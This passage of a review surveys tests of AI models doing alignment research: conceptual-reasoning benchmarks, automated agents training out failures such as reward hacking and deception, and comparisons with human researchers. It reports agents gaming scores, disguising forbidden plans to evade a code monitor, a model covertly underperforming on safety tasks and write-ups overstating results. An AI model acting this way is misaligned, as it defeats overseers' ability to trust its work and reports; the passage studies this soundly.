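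A later test fits that explanation. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a forum post from the same project, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it had to give a number straight away and 0.050 when it could reason first. Some reasoning seems to help a strong model, even if the 2025 models gained little from much more reasoning.

### Newer models and a larger dataset

The dataset has since grown, and its creators now call it LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine it with two other benchmarks in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research collaborated on the work.

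| Benchmark | Contents | What the score measures | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings | Agreement with experts' overall ratings | 60% |
| ACCoRD | 567 consistency tests that the team checked | Whether a model's separate answers fit together | 20% |
| DTBench | 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory | Correct answers | 20% |

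ACCoRD doesn't need expert opinion on the questions themselves. For example, it might compare one copy of a model's estimate of the probability of A with another copy's estimate of the probability that A and B are both true. The second estimate should never be higher. Failing such a test proves that something is wrong with the model's answers, but a model can pass and still be consistently mistaken.

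According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts disagree, even an ideal judge would score about 85. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that in about a year LMCA would start to lose its ability to distinguish the best models. Models have improved at judging arguments while the alignment literature has remained tiny, so scarce text has not prevented progress on this part of the work. LMCA can also test whether a model writes good critiques, though the index does not yet include that test. A second model rates the critiques after seeing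 the experts' ratings of other critiques of the same position.

### Training a model on the ratings

The ratings in a benchmark can also be used to train a model in the skill the benchmark measures. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to do this with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. The model reads a position and a critique and assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities.

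Training pushed the probabilities towards a bell-shaped curve centred on the expert's rating, so predictions close to that rating were penalised only slightly. If the model had been trained only to get the average right, it could have matched a middling rating by splitting its probability between the two extremes. The method needs only the ratings, so experts do not have to write out their reasoning, which would take them much longer.

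The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and training reduced the error on unseen critiques every time. On average, it closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8. In one split, the researchers then trained for longer on just 262 critiques, and the error fell from 0.111 to 0.053. An expert who spent 5 to 15 minutes on each critique could rate 262 short ones in 22 to 66 hours.

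Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. In one test set, experts had rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or below, but the original model gave 29 percent of them 0.9 or more. After training, it scored none of them that high. Drucker and Mahowald's model judge was also too lenient, but in this study a small amount of expert feedback largely corrected the problem.

The trained model could have learned merely to distrust fluent machine prose, so the researchers reworded the critiques to check. The improvement remained, though it was less reliable in Mandarin, at least until they trained the model for longer. These tests show that the model didn't simply memorise wording, but it might still use cues that survive a rewrite. Cooper also gave most of the training and test ratings, so the model may have partly learned Cooper's taste.

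In Carlsmith's terms, the Qwen model seems to have already been capable of much better judgement, and a little training elicited it. A modest set of good ratings may therefore help with this kind of conceptual work more than a much larger collection of essays would.

The harder step would be to use the judge's ratings to reward a model for writing good arguments, as AlphaProof used Lean to reward correct proofs. The judge is usually right but, unlike Lean, sometimes wrong, and the model could learn to exploit its errors. The researchers have not yet tried this and expect it to be a major challenge.

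### Decision problems with known answers

Oesterheld and other colleagues had already published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024. In these problems, an agent's choice gives evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do. DTBench, the decision-theory part of the index, has 537 handwritten questions on similar topics, nearly all by Oesterheld.

Suppose two copies of a model must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory judges a choice only by what it causes, so it recommends defecting, which earns a dollar more whatever the other copy does. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what the other copy will do. Since the two copies will probably choose the same way, it recommends cooperating,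 to get $2 rather than $1.

Philosophers have not settled which decision theory is right, but careful reasoning can usually establish what each theory recommends in a given case. DTBench has 407 capability questions with correct answers, which a second expert checked, and 130 questions about the model's own attitude, which have no correct answer. Random guessing would get 40 percent of the capability questions right, according to Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent, with Opus 5 answering any questions that Fable 5 refused. Models can therefore master the technical side of a disputed subject, but the capability questions leave almost no room to measure further improvement.

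Training on scored tasks can also change a model's opinion about the open question. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6, an open model, with reinforcement learning in games like the one above. The method favoured attempts that reasoned causally and defected over those that reasoned evidentially and cooperated. Afterwards the model was more sympathetic to causal decision theory, even in abstract discussion. A developer could unintentionally shift a model's views on a disputed question this way.

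### Whether to improve conceptual reasoning at all

The team behind these datasets wants models to become useful for conceptual safety research earlier relative to their other abilities. Cooper and Oesterheld argued for this in a post that Redwood Research published in October 2026. They accept that better reasoning could also help a misaligned model scheme, but they expect the benefit to safety to be larger.

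*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, a reply by williawa (2026), argues the opposite. It says that today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and that they are safe largely because they are too weak at conceptual reasoning to turn their scattered bad tendencies into a coherent plan. On this view, improving it early would leave developers less time to get safe help from models with narrower skills.

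The rankings are some evidence against the idea that developers could keep this weakness in place, since models improved at judging arguments as they improved at other things, before anyone had trained them on these ratings. The more modest worry about timing remains, because the datasets are meant to make conceptual reasoning improve sooner than it otherwise would. The team has some control over who uses the data because it restricts access. The early release included only about 500 of more than 1,000 critiques, and the team offered them only to people it knew or could easily assess.

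### Tasks with a score

Alignment researchers can do without expert ratings when a task has a measurable result. In an auditing game, for instance, one group gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. The first group knows what the flaw is, so anyone can check the second group's answer against it. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and improvements to a small model's training are also fairly easy to measure.

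frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, surveys what exists. AuditBench evaluates techniques for auditing models. SAEScientist-Bench takes its name from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for understandable patterns in a model's internal activity. AI companies also build or buy tasks of this kind, and at least two small data companies specialise in them. Each benchmark covers only one part of the field, and frmsaul wants someone to build a large one that covers many parts. It could show researchers which tasks they can hand to which models, and give AI companies a reason to compete on safety research.

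Even that benchmark would leave out much of the conceptual work, because someone who writes a scored task has already decided what to measure and why it matters. Other questions, such as whether a safety technique will still work on a much more capable model, are hard to score because the answer isn't available yet. frmsaul expects people to keep building threat models, designing new measures and interpreting surprising results while models handle the scored tasks.

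Cotton-Barratt sees less need to speed up the scored part. It requires many of the abilities that companies are already developing to automate capabilities research, so models will probably acquire them anyway. If so, the scarce contributions are choosing well what the models should measure and providing training data and benchmarks for conceptual work. frmsaul's proposal would still be useful for finding out what models can do, even if they learned little from it. However, a high score on AuditBench would not show that a model could devise a better test.

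## Tests of models doing alignment research

In 2026, Anthropic published several experiments in which Claude agents did most of an alignment study. The agents chose a method, tried it, read the results and tried again. In each experiment, people chose the score the agents had to raise, so the results apply mainly to empirical research.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April, Anthropic described an experiment by Wen and colleagues on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem Burns and colleagues studied in 2023. A weaker model labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels, including the mistakes. The goal is to make the stronger model perform as well as it would have with correct labels. Researchers use this setup as a stand-in for people trying to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

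They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained by the method − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 70 percent then scores 0.5.

Nine agents working in parallel closed almost all of the gap left by a method that human researchers had tuned for comparison. They reached 0.97 on a chat dataset after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

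The term "weak-to-strong supervision" dates only from 2023, so the agents had probably seen little text about it in training. But they could draw on an older and much larger literature about learning from unreliable labels. They could also score every attempt, because the researchers already had the correct labels. People supervising a system on questions that nobody can answer would have no such labels. The score also doesn't settle whether a method that works with a weak model as teacher would work with a human teacher, which is partly a conceptual question.

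### Ten alignment failures

Other agents have worked on bad behaviour directly. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then tested the idea on a larger scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small open models out of each of ten kinds of misbehaviour.

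The study first appeared in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version dropped "reliably" from the title and limited it to "well-characterized" failures, which in practice means failures that already have good tests. It also replaced "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" with evaluations chosen beforehand as the test of whether a fix worked. This correction is fair because people choose the evaluations.

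Each run began with four agents that searched the web for earlier work and wrote an entry on every useful method, with enough detail to reproduce it. Five research agents then worked in parallel. Each read the entries and the latest results, searched the web again, ranked a few ideas, and wrote up the best as a short paper before seeing how well it worked. A monitoring agent read the code to make sure the method used no benchmark questions and no training text from Claude or another larger model.

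If the monitor approved the code, the research agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result to a forum that all five agents could read. It then began again with a fresh context and a file of notes on what it had tried. Each run lasted until the scores stopped rising, up to 48 hours.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

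(score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

On one hallucination benchmark, for example, the untrained model scored 0.577, so raising the score to 0.75 would close about 41 percent of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the results on each benchmark, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third would score 40 percent overall, compared with 57 percent under an ordinary average.

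The table gives the results that Chen and colleagues reported for the best method in each run.

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to remove | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
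| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request wrapped in an adversarial prompt | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | 40% |
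| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Some of these benchmarks were closer to the originals than others. The one for power seeking used new games from the same collection, while the one for prompt injection moved the problem to an agent that uses tools.

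The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the targets. They reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. But when agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, so much of the success depended on the variety of tests the researchers gathered.

### What the training cost, and how little data it needed

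A method could not win if it significantly lowered the target model's score on any of three tests of general ability. This requirement was loose, because each test had only 200 or 300 questions and a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Chen and colleagues report that scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The method that closed 96 percent of the gap on reward hacking also lost 10 points on school mathematics problems. Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but these figures do not support so strong a claim.

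The agents did not need many examples of good behaviour. About three-quarters of the methods they tried used the target model's own answers as part of the training data, and larger training sets did not give better scores.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. By comparison, Tülu 3, an open model, used about 300,000 pairs of answers at a similar stage of training.

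The comparison with the released model favours the agent, because the agent had to improve only the behaviour that the audit measured, whereas Anthropic trained the released model for many other purposes too. The early version had also already trained on some alignment data. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which greatly weakened the effect of alignment midtraining in Baines and colleagues' stress test. Still, the agents changed a disposition despite a shortage of examples.

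### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen's team turned each idea into code, trained the target model three times and scored the results.

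On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. A run took 6.4 hours on average to do this. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero after the check on general ability.

The test favored the agents, because the people submitted one version of each idea and never saw a score, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure and kept the best. Some of the agents' advantage is luck, since the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the method is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

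Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap and the researchers closed 20 percent. The 85 percent is the average for the best method from each of several runs, while the 20 percent is the average for all six human proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea differed mainly in the details. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it would have given without pressure. An agent can work out the details by trying one version after another, which the people had no chance to do. A fairer experiment would give researchers the same scoring program and a few days to use it.

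Even so, the agents were cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that one agent's model use costs $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the GPUs. A single human idea could cost up to $1,200 in wages at $150 an hour.

Starting the agents from a human idea did not help. Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs one human proposal each, with instructions to try it faithfully before changing or abandoning it. These runs reached about the same scores as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human proposals made no difference either.

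Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the agents in both groups had read the same published work, nearly all of it written by people. One more idea from an expert added little to that reading, but the experiment did not test how well the agents would have done without that reading.

### How much the agents relied on published work

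The agents' methods closely resembled published ones. On sycophancy, 98 percent of proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following the approach of one 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95 percent were to train the model to prefer one answer to another, mostly by a standard published technique.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered, using sycophancy as the test case. The share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent without the initial literature review, and from 23.3 to 17.1 percent without the shared forum. Blocking internet access had no detectable effect. Each figure comes from a single run, and the complete system's score differed by six points between the two comparisons, so chance could explain much of both drops.

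If the effect of the literature review is real, it suggests that the small volume of alignment text is not a serious obstacle to this kind of work. The agents looked up a few relevant papers and used the benchmark scores to find out which methods worked, so they did not need to have memorised thousands of alignment papers. Trying a wrong or useless recommendation from a paper wasted about half an hour of training.

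The same dependence could be a weakness where nobody has published a promising method. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had already studied widely, so the agents always had earlier work to refine. The agents also made the least progress on sycophancy, even though nearly all of them followed the literature there.

The agents could produce less familiar methods when required to. In two extra runs, a language model rejected any proposal it did not consider novel enough. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41, so by this measure the agents' usual proposals were already about as novel as the experts'. The more novel methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for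 sycophancy.

### Cheating and holding back

A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, agents wrote training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in 8 they tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor that approved the code. Some attempts fell into more than one category. No cheating attempt became the reported method for any failure, and only one reached the top three, by luck.

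The monitor that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for later models. Scores can also understate what a model can do. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught its GPT-6 Astra model covertly underperforming on safety research tasks.

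### Machine-learning research as a comparison

Models have trained on far more text about machine learning than about alignment. If scarce text were the main thing holding them back in alignment research, they should be clearly better at finding new machine-learning methods.

Epoch AI tested this with a method that the models could not have read about. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to match the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated their results. In the full report (Owen, 2026), two newer models that knew of the technique did better but still did not fully match it.

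This evidence covers one technique and a handful of models, but it is a useful warning about the link between text and research ability. The models could build on the whole machine-learning literature up to that point, but that was not enough for them to succeed. Even the newer models, which knew of the answer, were not fully successful.

Other tests also found few new ideas. The company Prime Intellect had agents compete to speed up the training of a small language model. It cut them off from the internet because earlier agents had seemed to focus too much on existing work. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, although some models chose and ran their experiments much better than others. *TasteVal* (2026) sorted 540 machine-learning experiments proposed by 18 models into four classes, from "Tuned", which includes trying different settings, to "Invented". None counted as "Invented",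 but neither did any of the experiments that human participants submitted, so a lack of invention did not distinguish models from people in this test.

*Scientist World* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Agents designed a method from scratch, without source code, and then competed with a reproduction of a published paper's method. They beat the reproduction in 74 percent of attempts, and in 84 percent when they could start from it. Any margin of victory counted as a win, while Epoch AI measured how much of one large improvement agents could match. The agents in *Scientist World* may also have known of better methods than the one in the paper. Together, the results suggest that models are good at improving a score with known techniques but much less dependable at finding a new one that matters.

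### Open-ended questions

In all these tests, the agents knew what they had to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own paper on each, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's versions. They had spent months on the same questions, and the agent could not look up their findings.

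One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was close to alignment research. It was about the personas, or characters, that language models take on, and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that no longer resembles its training data. The authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both of which mean rejection.

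The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the ones the human authors had started with.

The agents did much worse at deciding what to do with those hypotheses. The persona agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tested a few signals on small datasets and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

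The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. Across fifteen rounds, an agent's reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed serious problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

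Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the agent did no worse on the question close to alignment than on the one from mainstream machine learning. A shortage of alignment text is unlikely to be the main reason for its mistakes, because it made the same ones on the machine learning question, where text is plentiful.

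The results fit better with the complaint that published papers leave out the work behind them. The agents were good at programming, for which there are tests and public records of people fixing their mistakes, but bad at knowing when to abandon an approach or when the evidence was too weak. However, a lack of training feedback or weaknesses in the software that managed the agents could also explain this pattern. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train a model on records of researchers changing their minds and see whether it made better decisions.

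OpenAI's staff see a similar mixture in ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35 percent. Staff also spent more time on safety and alignment, with documented workweeks up 77 percent between January and September. Part of that increase followed a security incident in July, so it does not mean that agents were less useful for safety than for other research.

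### Conceptual alignment work

In these experiments, experts never reviewed a threat model, or an argument that a system is safe, written by a model. The expert ratings of critiques come closest, but they mostly concern short arguments about a position someone else chose. Models' results on measurable tasks therefore do not settle the part of Carlsmith's worry that matters most for conceptual research.

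People did most of the conceptual work in Anthropic's August study. They decided which failures were worth fixing, what counted as an example of each, and which benchmarks measured it. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They note that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. An agent that can only raise benchmark scores can't work on those failures.

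Kirgis and colleagues' method could be adapted to test this. A researcher with an unpublished threat model could give an agent the question behind it, and other experts could compare the agent's answer with the researcher's without knowing which is which. The researcher should not be the only judge, because they may be attached to a wrong answer. Reviewers from several schools of thought could better tell whether an argument is good or merely familiar.

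Their verdicts would still be noisy. Kirgis and colleagues note that in 2014 and 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent some papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them, even though reviewers in that field can look at experimental results. A test of conceptual alignment research would need many questions and several reviewers for each answer. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because a careful review takes an expert days.
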